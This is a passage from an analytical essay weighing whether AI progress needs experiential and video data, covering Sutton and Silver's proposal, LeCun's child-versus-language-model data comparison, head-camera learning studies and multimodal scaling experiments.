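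Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks each proof. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this to agents that act over months or years and learn continually from the results. Rewards would come from measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of the agent's plan. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent could learn from the measured strength of a new material. They argue that a model trained on human thinking from 300 years ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed experiments to get any further.

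*Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes a talk in which Sutton argued that AI needs data that is "not static but experiential". People who want to collect recordings agree with him that human text is running out and that AI needs more contact with the physical world. But a video shows only somebody else's actions, and it doesn't change as the machine improves. By Sutton's standard, even a million hours of video of people folding towels is human data to imitate, and only a robot's own trials would count as experience.

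Experience also doesn't have to be physical. AlphaProof's only environment was a proof checker, and a coding agent can learn by running programs. Someone could therefore accept the argument for learning from experience and still see no reason to collect data from the physical world, such as video filmed in kitchens.

Events since the essay appeared in April 2025 support part of it. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics and code, where attempts require few resources and a program can often check them. There is less evidence for agents that learn continually over months.

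### When nobody can check the answer

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an earlier generation of reinforcement learning mastered board games and video games but did not extend to open-ended problems, where success has no single definition. They propose that a second network could combine the world's many signals, such as costs, exam results and energy use, to suit what the user wants. They only sketch this idea and don't test it. Khatri and colleagues don't test it either, because their experiments cover only mathematics and code.

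These signals are easy to measure but often differ slightly from the goal. A tutoring program rewarded for exam results may teach students to pass the exam rather than understand the subject. Silver and Sutton expect users' complaints to correct such mistakes over time. That seems plausible for a tutor, but much less so when the harm is slow or hard to notice. Some results also take too long to arrive. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however quickly an AI designs it.

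Open-ended office work has a similar problem, because no program can reliably check whether a research report highlights the right finding. That may be one reason why models that excel at mathematics fell short of Epoch AI's standards for its own staff. But models have improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which shows that progress is possible without a perfect check.

An unreliable check does the most damage early in training, when the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose a camera system judges whether a robot has folded a shirt and wrongly passes 5% of failures. If the robot succeeds once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts produce 10 real successes and about 50 false ones, so about five out of six rewards go to failures. If the robot already succeeds half the time, only about one reward in 21 is wrong.

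Physical attempts are also slow. Khatri and colleagues' standard batch contained 768 attempts, so 1,000 training steps would take 768,000. A computer can run many of these at once. A single robot that needed a minute for each attempt would have to work nonstop for almost a year and a half, and someone would have to unfold the shirt after each one. A simulator avoids this delay, but the quality of what the robot learns there depends on how accurately the simulator models cloth.

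Demonstrations can help with both problems. A robot that begins by copying people will succeed more often, so it wastes fewer attempts and the checker's mistakes matter less. If this works, developers need only enough recordings for the robot to succeed some of the time, which may be far fewer than they would need to reach human level by imitation alone.

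## The argument from what a child sees

By age four, a child has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model takes in as text. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and professor at New York University, uses this comparison to argue that AI cannot reach human level on text alone. On this view, language models know little about the physical world because people never wrote most of that knowledge down, so developers need to train on video and other sensory data. LeCun has founded a company to do this.

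### How LeCun counts the data

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, set out the comparison in four steps:

1. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 58 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about one byte a second, so the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second.
3. Over four years this adds up to 115 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds down to 1.1 × 10¹⁴.
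4. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it.

LeCun argues that this experience lets a 10-year-old clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and lets a 17-year-old learn to drive in 20 hours. In a lecture, he said current AI is "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He concludes that the knowledge AI lacks comes from watching the world and acting in it.

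The child's estimated lead has shrunk a lot in two years. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun (2025) used the lower rate and the larger training set, and with those figures the child has seen about 1.3 times as much data. That lead depends on how many bytes a token takes up. Villalobos and colleagues used four bytes per token for ordinary text, which would mean the model has seen slightly more data than the child.

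If children saw 50 times as much data, the amount alone might explain why they understand the physical world better. But if the totals are about equal, the difference in understanding must come from the kind of data or from the learner.

LeCun does not believe that more data would be enough. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he said that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text, and that the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before it gets to advanced AI. The calculation supports this. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in about half an hour, which is as much as a child sees by the age of four. V-JEPA 2, a video model of the type LeCun favours, trained on a million hours, about 62 times as much. LeCun credits this family of models with "some level of common sense", which is a good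 deal less than a child has. So he is arguing that real-world data is necessary, and his argument doesn't support the claim that it is sufficient.

### Bytes and information

Bytes measure storage, and video of a blank wall can take up as much of it as video of a busy kitchen. Other ways of measuring what reaches a child give lower totals. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) cites an estimate that the optic nerves carry about 10 megabits a second, or 1.25 megabytes. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, has argued that the signal could be compressed to less than 1 megabyte a second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech have estimated that human behaviour reflects only about 10 bits a second, however much the senses take in.

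| Source of the rate | Rate | Total by age four | Compared with 90 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 terabytes | 13 times |
| LeCun, 2026 | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes | 1.3 times |
| Optic nerve estimate | 1.25 megabytes a second | 72 terabytes | 0.8 times |
| Chollet | under 1 megabyte a second | under 58 terabytes | under 0.65 times |
| Zheng and Meister | 10 bits a second | 72 megabytes | less than a millionth |

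Zheng and Meister's figure isn't a fair replacement for LeCun's because it measures what people do, such as typing or choosing a move in a game. A child who watches someone pour water may learn something without doing anything.

Chollet's objection is better, but text can be compressed too, and a language model's loss measures by how much. At a loss of about 1.9, a program that used the model's predictions could store each token in 2.7 bits instead of the 24 that LeCun assumes, which would shrink the whole training set to about 10 terabytes. The child's total would fall below that only if the signal from the eyes could be compressed more than tenfold, to less than 0.18 megabytes a second. That may be possible, but the signal is already heavily compressed when it leaves the eye. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* roughly estimates that the optic nerves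 carry only about one part in 3,000 of the detail that the eye could resolve.

Counting in tokens gives a very different result. Villalobos and colleagues treated a second of video as equivalent to 30 tokens of text. At that rate, a child's 58 million seconds amount to 1.7 billion tokens, about 1/17,000 of the language model's training set. Even at 300 tokens a second, the child's total is less than a thousandth of the model's. Depending on the unit, the same four years of sight can be slightly more data than the model had or a tiny fraction of it, and neither unit measures how much there is to learn.

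Much of what a child sees is also repetitive. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), a study of children's and adults' vision, gives a rate of 2.56 gaze fixations a second for 4- to 6-year-olds. At that rate, a child would make about 150 million fixations over 16,000 hours, a large share of them on the same rooms, toys and faces.

LeCun replies that the data is redundant but dense with information about how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. This deserves to be taken seriously because a model that learns by prediction needs redundancy. If each moment had nothing to do with the last, there would be nothing to predict. A dropped spoon falls every time, and the child has to learn this regularity. But the thousandth spoon adds very little to the first hundred, so redundancy also makes most of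 the data unnecessary.

The podcaster Lex Fridman raised a different objection in an interview with LeCun, suggesting that text is already a distillation and may contain enough to work out how the physical world behaves. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive. For example, people can picture a water bottle after a quarter turn without using words.

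Since then, progress in AI has narrowed the disagreement. LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics as weaknesses of language models. By 2026, he was asking why AI could write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't clean a house. His argument is now strongest for physical skills and gives the transfer claim only weak support.

### People born blind, and what evolution supplies

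LeCun's total comes entirely from the optic nerves, yet people born blind learn to talk, reason and do every kind of intellectual work. Each auditory nerve has roughly 30,000 fibres, so by LeCun's method the two ears deliver about 3.5 terabytes in four years, or 3% of the figure for sight. Touch and movement also supply data, but the amount is harder to estimate.

A defender of LeCun can answer that a blind child still picks things up, drops them and bumps into furniture, and so has plenty of contact with the physical world. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, even a simulated one. This is a reasonable defence of grounding, but not of the byte count, because if children can learn without sight, the volume of visual data can't be what separates them from language models. This defence also suggests that developers should focus less on video and more on touch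 and action.

A child also starts with whatever evolution has provided. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI developers should imitate this. They propose an outer search that, like evolution, looks for good starting states, and an inner process in which each learner develops from its starting state through experience. The learner would also decide for itself when to watch and when to act. In current AI, engineers make those decisions, and the deployed model learns essentially nothing.

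Dupoux and colleagues say a bigger training set would not solve the problem. Real life keeps producing cases that no training set contained, and it changes over time, so a system has to be able to learn after deployment.

A child's genome is too small to hold anything like a recording of what its ancestors experienced over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's total for sight. It could, however, hold instructions for building a very good learner. To the extent that such instructions explain what children can do, more video would not give an AI system the same advantage.

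### The same gap counted in words

Counting the words a child hears, instead of what the child sees, points towards the opposite conclusion. *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, an estimate it calls "ludicrously high", and gets 105 million words in four years. The real number is probably in the tens of millions. LeCun's language model trains on about 20 trillion words, 190,000 times the 105 million figure.

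One explanation is that sights, sounds and touch make up for the missing words, as LeCun believes. The other is that children are much more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from the same amount of data. If LeCun is right, developers should record more of the world. If sample efficiency explains the gap, they should look for better learning methods, and a million more hours of video would not make much difference.

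The comparison is a little unfair because a language model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, while a four-year-old has learned only one or two languages. But comparing the model with an adult doesn't narrow the gap much. At the same inflated rate, a 20-year-old would have heard about 526 million words, still 38,000 times fewer than the model was trained on.

Known methods for training models on less text close very little of this gap. Even with the 13-fold saving in data that Mandal and colleagues achieved, the model would need more than 10,000 times as many words as the four-year-old.

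Human vision also doesn't seem to improve with experience the way networks do. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* found that the ability to recognise objects in distorted pictures was largely in place by age five, although adults have seen many times more than a five-year-old has. The study takes this as indirect evidence that more data doesn't necessarily make human recognition more robust.

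Researchers can test the two explanations by training models on recordings of what children see and hear. If AI lacks data, an ordinary model should learn a good deal from these recordings. If it learns little, and a model trained with a different method learns much more from the same recordings, the learning method matters more than the data.

### What models learn to see from children's recordings

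Collections of such recordings are recent and still quite small. *SAYCam*, one of the main ones, contains video from head-mounted cameras that children wore over two years. An early study, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), trained image models on it without labels. The footage amounted to about one week of a child's visual experience, and the study estimated that matching a two-and-a-half-year-old would take roughly 100 times as much.

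Animals allow a more controlled comparison. Researchers had raised newborn chicks in a bare environment with a single object in it. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) trained a standard type of image model on views from the same kind of environment, and the models learned to recognise high-level features of the object. A newborn sees an object from many angles as it moves around, so it may take in around 430,000 images in its first day. Animals may therefore have more data than their short lives suggest. The study matched the surroundings but not the number of images, so it doesn't show whether chicks or models learn more efficiently.

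Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result so far in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a model on BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera video. Its 868 hours, about three months of waking life, come from 34 children between about five months and five years old. They also trained a model on 132 hours from one child, less than 1% of the time a child is awake by the age of four.

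Their method gives the model two frames from a video, less than half a second apart. The model sees all of the first frame but only a tenth of the second, scattered in small patches, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches are useful mainly for working out what has moved. This forces the model to separate how things look from how they move.

The model gets no further training for particular tasks. To find the outline of a cup, a program shifts one small patch of the cup and checks which other parts of the picture the model predicts will move with it. Similar manipulations give the distance to objects and the path of each point between frames.

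The model trained on the children's recordings did well on all four abilities that the team tested:

- **Motion:** it was competitive with specialised systems on real videos, though slightly worse than them on computer-generated ones. Those systems had learned from labelled examples.
- **Depth:** it judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It beat GPT-4o and other general-purpose models of that period, but not the best specialised system that used two views.
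- **Objects:** it matched several systems trained on labelled images at finding where objects begin and end, but did slightly worse than SAM 2, which had learned from a very large amount of human labelling.
- **Short physical events:** it scored close to 100% on most kinds of event, such as a hand pushing one object into another or pulling away its support.

The model trained on one child's video did about as well on most of these tasks, even when it processed the recordings only once and in order of the child's age. A version trained on eight times as much video, about 7,000 hours of much more varied footage, was only somewhat better at them.

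The recordings contained enough information for the task, but whether a model could learn it depended heavily on the training method. Aw and colleagues got much worse results when they hid the same share of both frames instead of showing the first one in full. V-JEPA 2 did very well on the physical events after its usual training on large amounts of video, but a version trained on BabyView did not.

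The physics test was fairly easy, however. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to what happened than the starting frame was, and the model was shown where the hand would end up. Aw and colleagues did not test whether the model treats a hidden object as still existing, which would require a longer memory, and they tested the effect of an object's weight only informally. They did not study the names or categories of objects, planning, or predictions more than a moment ahead. When the future is uncertain, the model produces a blur. They did not give the tests to children, and assumed that people would score near the maximum.

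This is good evidence that a machine can acquire basic visual abilities from much less video than a child sees. But it is far from showing that the same machine could clear a table, because the machine never had to choose an action.

### What models learn about words

Language has been much harder to learn from the same kind of recordings. The first encouraging result came in 2024, when Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a model on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child and the speech around that child. The model turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training moved the lists closer together when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and further apart otherwise. The model learned to match a number of words with the things they refer to, which shows that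 some word learning is possible without built-in knowledge of language.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children and a separate model for each. The models learned some words from all three children's recordings, although what people said matched what the child was seeing more closely in some families than in others.

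*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test and got much worse results. The researchers trained models on 863 hours of BabyView, essentially the same recordings that Aw and colleagues used, and tested them on more than 3,700 questions about nouns, adjectives and grammar. The test words ranged from common to rare, and all of them appeared in the models' training data.

The team also measured how closely speech matched the picture by scoring how well each utterance fitted its frame, then shuffling the pairs and scoring them again. An alignment of 0 means the real pairs fit no better than the shuffled ones, and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap. They trained two kinds of model on several datasets of similar size, one to match pictures with sentences and the other to write captions for pictures.

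| Training data | Alignment | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photos with captions | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models trained on head-camera video learned almost nothing that the test could detect. A plausible reason is that a caption describes its photo, while a parent who says "time for your bath" may be talking to a child who is looking at a toy. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examined this mismatch.

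To test whether the mismatch caused the low scores, Lin and colleagues assigned some of the photo captions to the wrong pictures. With every caption shuffled, both kinds of model fell to chance. With three quarters shuffled, the matching model still scored 61.2%, while the captioning model dropped to 50.9%. The matching model, unlike the captioning model, can therefore handle a lot of irrelevant speech as long as enough of the rest fits. The recordings also differ from the captioned photos in other ways, including blur, awkward angles and utterances that average only five words, so poor alignment may not fully explain the low scores.

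These results are consistent with the earlier ones from SAYCam, because a model can learn to connect some words with objects and still fail a test that includes rare words and sentence structure. But they suggest that the earlier success covered a fairly small part of what a child learns.

Training with pictures didn't improve the models' scores on language alone either. One text model, trained on BabyView's transcripts, scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and meaning before training with pictures and 71.4% afterwards. The other fell from 58.8% to 54.6%. This is a small piece of evidence against the transfer claim, though the models were small and combined images with text in simple ways.

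Both kinds of model may have had too little data. At ten waking hours a day, 863 hours is less than three months, and a three-month-old understands hardly any words. Nobody knows how the same models would do with 16,000 hours. But the results with captioned photos show that these models can learn considerably more from a dataset of similar size when the words fit the pictures.

Lin and colleagues think better methods could learn more from the recordings. A model might connect a word with something that was in view a few seconds earlier, follow where the speaker is looking or pointing, or use what the child is doing. They have set up a public challenge in which entrants may train only on BabyView. If an entrant closes much of the gap with models trained on web data, that would be strong evidence that the learning method had been holding earlier models back.

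A company could quickly record more hours than any child experiences. Memories.ai reports collecting a million hours a month, and at that rate it records as much as a four-year-old's whole waking life in about half a day. But the people wearing its cameras are mostly adults at work, and in Lin and colleagues' tests, models trained on adults' head-camera video did no better than guessing.

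## Experiments on training with images and video

The models trained on head-camera video learned few words, but they were small and each had less than 1,000 hours of recordings. Larger experiments with images and web video are a better test of the transfer claim that such data will also improve reasoning outside physical tasks. In these experiments, visual data has hardly changed how well models predict ordinary text, but it has improved their answers to written questions about mazes and maps and greatly reduced the amount of navigation and robot data they need.

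### Training one model on text and vision

A network trained on two kinds of data may do better on each than two separate networks would, which researchers call synergy. It may also do worse, because both kinds of data compete for the same parameters. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, fitted scaling laws to pairs such as speech and text. They used the laws to predict the scale at which a joint model would match the average of two separate ones, and then trained a speech-and-text model that passed this point.

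For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained models on images and text together. The loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.049, almost the same exponent as for GPT-3. However, the models produced only text, and the main result averaged the loss over all the data, so it could not show whether vision needs more data than language does.

Most models that handle images start out as language models that have already been trained, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the pictures. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a single network from scratch on web text, video, captioned images and recordings of robots moving around. The team was from Meta and New York University, and LeCun was one of the senior authors. The network learned text by predicting the next token. It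 learned images and video frames by diffusion, which meant removing noise added to a numerical description of each picture.

One component, an encoder called SigLIP 2 that turned each picture into numbers, had already been trained on images paired with text and was not trained further. So the experiment shows what the main network gains from visual data, but not what a model can learn from vision without help from language. Models that worked on raw pixels instead had similar text results but generated worse images.

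### How much visual data a larger model needs

Tong and colleagues measured separately how much data a model needs for text and for images. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' equal-compute method, which finds the best model size at each of several fixed compute budgets.

The best amount of text grew as compute to the power 0.53, close to the earlier result for language models, and the best amount of visual data grew as compute to the power 0.63. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would want about 39 times as much text and 78 times as much visual data.

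The difference is larger when expressed in terms of model size. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of visual data to text should be 14 times higher for a model with 100 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion, and 51 times higher for one with a trillion. These figures compare each larger model's ratio with the smallest model's, so the largest model doesn't necessarily need 51 times as much visual data as text. Because the ratio rises with model size, no single training run could suit both kinds of data. The developer would have to train on too little visual data or use compute on more text than the model needs.

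A mixture-of-experts model reduces this conflict. It contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more parameters without needing more compute per token. With this design, the exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision, and by the same calculation the ratio would rise tenfold instead of 51-fold. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the comparisons only went up to about 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-3.

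Three later studies got different exponents:

- Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, used no vision encoder and fed patches of each image directly into the network.
- Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models with and without a pretrained encoder.
- Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, converted images into tokens, much like text, and fitted a formula to 268 training runs.

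| Study and design | Exponent for text data | Exponent for visual data | Growth in visual data for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary network | 0.53 | 0.63 | 78 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | 83 times |
| Wu and colleagues, no encoder | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 9 to 14 times |
| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | 0.58 | 0.54 | 41 times |
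| Chen and colleagues, no encoder | 0.57 | 0.43 | 19 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times |

The encoder explains part of the disagreement. Without one, the main network has to learn to extract information from images as well as to use it, so extra compute is better used for a larger model. The studies also measured different things. For their vision loss, Tong and colleagues measured the error in reconstructing pictures, while Chen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text that accompanies pictures. So there is no single answer to how much visual data a large model needs.

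A pretrained encoder may matter less at larger scale. Chen and colleagues predict that models without one will catch up at around 10²² operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train recent flagship models. They expect this sooner for science questions with simple diagrams, and much later for describing photographs or reading text in images. In their experiments, models without an encoder improved slowly at first, then the loss dropped sharply as the models began to use the image. An experiment that ended before this drop would have underestimated how much the models could learn from visual data.

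Repeating visual data seems to help less than repeating text. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a second pass over the same images is worth 63% as much as the same amount of new data, a third is worth 23% and a fifth only 3%. Even unlimited passes would be worth only about twice the original set, compared with 16 times in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for text. The difference may be partly due to Khandelwal and colleagues' use of a mixture of experts, a design that overfits sooner than ordinary networks.

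### What visual data does for text

Tong and colleagues tested how visual data affects language by training one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video without captions slightly improved prediction of held-out web text but slightly worsened prediction of a less familiar collection. Adding captioned images instead gave the worst text results of the mixtures they compared. In a separate comparison at 10²¹ operations, an ordinary network had a perplexity (lower is better) of 13.3 when trained on both kinds of data and 13.6 when trained on text alone. A mixture of experts did better with text alone, at 12.0 compared with 12.3 for both.

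Tong and colleagues reasonably conclude that training on video does not harm a model's language performance. But their result gives little support to the claim that learning transfers from video to language, because doubling the training data by adding video barely improved the model's text prediction.

They suspected that captions hurt because they are unlike ordinary web text, and that the pictures are harmless. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), casts doubt on this. It trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of visual data, mostly without captions. Compared with training on text alone, adding video raised text perplexity by 0.052, and adding photographs raised it by 0.075.

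The same study paired text with images of a single colour. Perplexity fell by 0.211, more than it did with any of the realistic images. A plain blue square can't teach a model anything about the world, so the improvement must have come from some other effect on training. This makes it risky to treat a small gain in text prediction as a sign that a model has learned about the physical world from video.

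Khandelwal and colleagues found that training a model on visual data interferes with its learning of text. By their formula, adding 100 billion visual tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. It also leaves the model with about 4% fewer effective parameters for text.

Wu and colleagues found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. They trained models on captioned images and on documents that mix text with images. With one visual token for every ten text tokens, a model needed about 5% less compute on the text part of its training to match the loss of a text-only model. With three for every ten, it needed 10% less. But the visual part used more compute than this saved, so total compute was 4.7% higher in the first case and 16.9% higher in the second. Some of the saving may have come from the writing in the captions and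 documents.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that existing formulas cannot represent synergy, so some of these disagreements may come from the formulas. In all these studies, the effect on ordinary text is only a few per cent, whether positive or negative.

### Mazes and maps without pictures

A model could still improve at one kind of reasoning without a noticeable change in its average text loss. Wu and colleagues looked for such gains using 16 text-only tests of mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge. All their models trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also trained on up to 75 billion visual tokens. Average accuracy across the tests was about the same with and without the visual data.

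Spatial reasoning was the exception. Models that had trained with images did better on two of the tasks, which involved answering questions about mazes and maps described in words. The difference was small for the smallest models, with 71 million and 128 million active parameters, but considerably larger by 3 billion.

This is the best evidence so far for the transfer claim, because the questions contained no images and the advantage grew with scale. The result is still narrow, since mazes and maps are close to what pictures show. The models trained with images had also processed 30% more data, including the text that came with the images. Any gain in mathematics or coding was too small to show up in the average.

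These experiments do not show what happens in the largest models. The longest runs by Tong and colleagues used roughly 10²² operations, about a thousandth of the compute that Chen and colleagues estimate for Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model from early 2026. Tong and colleagues measured language ability by perplexity, did not test mathematics or coding, and did not apply reinforcement learning. They also left out documents that mix text with images. No published experiment has compared models at the scale of today's leading ones that were trained with and without video and then given the same reinforcement learning.

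### What text does for vision

Transfer from language to vision is easier to find. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of visual data, their models got better at generating images, partly because the images had to match written descriptions. They also found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other data answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This was true whether the other data was video, captioned images or plain text.

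*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also found that adding text improved every visual ability it measured, including generating images without a written description. But learning to generate images did little to improve the model's language ability or its answers to questions about pictures.

A model can learn something about vision before it is trained on any images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on text alone, then used a fairly small set of images to connect them to a vision encoder. They trained 16 of these models on one kind of text each, such as code, law or literature. The models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing were among the best at visual tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, as were those trained on texts about art and food, which describe how things look.

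Han and colleagues distinguish reasoning about a picture from perceiving what is in it. The ability to reason came mainly from text that involves reasoning, and it kept improving as the share of such text rose. Perception depended more on the vision encoder and on the images used in the final training. Text describing the visual world helped, but a small amount provided most of the benefit.

This weakens the argument that text leaves out the physical world and that models therefore need video. Text evidently contains much of the structure needed to reason about a scene, although it is a poor substitute for images when a model has to recognise what is in the scene.

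Transfer can also fail between two tasks that both use images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from the images a model learned to draw, but kept it in the images the model learned to describe. The model could then recognise yellow objects but not draw them. Knowledge of size, number and position transferred better, but mostly only from describing to drawing. If learning to recognise yellow doesn't automatically teach a model to draw it, it seems optimistic to expect videos of pouring to improve how a model plans experiments.

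### Does a lower vision loss mean better answers?

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that a lower vision loss often does not make a model better at tasks. They trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on a fixed total of 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images, and varied only when the images appeared in training. Some models trained on both from the start, while others trained on text first, with the images concentrated near the end.

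Holding the images back reduced the loss on captions. In one comparison of the larger models, it fell from 0.966 to 0.903, but accuracy on two tests with questions about pictures rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point. These models also predicted answers about documents better, though the smaller models showed no consistent trend on that test. The text loss rose and, as one would expect, scores on text tests fell.

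Liew and colleagues suggest that questions about pictures require both vision and language, so improving one at the expense of the other helps little. Visual scores did rise when a larger model reduced both losses. Tong and colleagues, however, found that the image loss and the quality of generated images improved together. The two results concern different losses and tests. Liew and colleagues also used small models, so caption loss may be a better guide to performance at larger scale.

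They also found that text did almost nothing to reduce the caption loss. A text token was worth 0.013 of a caption token, so it would take about 77 text tokens to replace one caption token. Yet in other experiments text clearly improved answers to questions about pictures. The loss on short captions therefore seems to leave out much of what language contributes to vision.

When images are introduced in training also matters for anyone hoping to add video to an existing language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a series of runs with a trillion tokens each, in which most visual abilities were worse the longer a model trained on text alone first. Models that trained longer on text alone attended less to the image and relied more on what they had learned from text. Training on vision first and language later, which is closer to the order in which children develop, was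 not better than training on both together.

### General video for navigation

Visual data has had much clearer benefits for physical tasks. Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and trained it to predict what the camera would see next. A model that predicts the result of an action is called a world model, and a program can use it to plan. The program predicted where each of 120 sequences of movements would lead, refined the best ones, and chose the sequence whose predicted final view looked most like a picture of the goal.

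Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video gave better plans than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Captioned images and text also helped, but video helped most. The team then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Results were already competitive at a 1% share, and raising it further brought almost no improvement.

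One per cent is still 2 billion tokens, or around 8 million images at 256 tokens each. The planning test also used existing recordings, so it didn't show what happens when a robot acts on a bad prediction. But the experiment supports the physical-skill claim, because it shows that general video can replace most of the specialised data for at least one physical skill. It is not evidence about reasoning in other areas.

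### V-JEPA 2 and prediction without pixels

A program that predicts future video pixel by pixel has to guess details that nobody could know, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's preferred approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), avoids this by predicting a more abstract description of the scene. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to more than a million hours of internet video.

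Training works as follows:

1. A program divides a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these lists to guess the lists for the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the full clip and provides the correct lists.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

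The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every block the same list. Using a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly helps prevent this. Because the target is a description and not the picture itself, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving object.

Assran and colleagues found that more data improved their video model only modestly. A version with 300 million parameters, trained on 2 million videos, had an average accuracy of about 84% on six tests of recognising actions and objects. Increasing the collection to 22 million videos added 1.0 percentage point. Enlarging the model to a billion parameters then added 1.5 points, training it for longer added 0.8, and using longer clips at higher resolution brought the average to 88.2%. In a separate comparison, selecting the more useful scenes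 from a large YouTube collection added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in videos did. Accuracy was already high, which may have limited how much improvement these tests could show.

Passive video does not show what a robot's own actions will do, so the team added a second stage. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from the DROID collection. This predictor estimates the description of the next frame from the current view, the position of the arm and a possible movement. The robot gets a picture of the goal for each task. A program searches for movements whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture, and repeats the search as the arm moves.

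The system controlled Franka robot arms in two laboratories without any training data from either one. It could grasp and move unfamiliar objects using a single camera, with no task-specific training or rewards. Its 62 hours of robot data equal about a week and a half of full-time work, which is very little for that result.

However, the tasks were simple, and someone had to provide pictures of the goal and of intermediate steps, which would be awkward for a job like cleaning a kitchen. Planning was also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that the system needed about 16 seconds for each action. That is far too slow to catch a falling cup, but much faster than planning by generating pixels, which took about four minutes under comparable conditions.

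Assran and colleagues also connected the video encoder to a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the combination did very well for its size on questions about what happened in videos. The scores do not show whether the language model got better at reasoning about anything else.

### After V-JEPA 2

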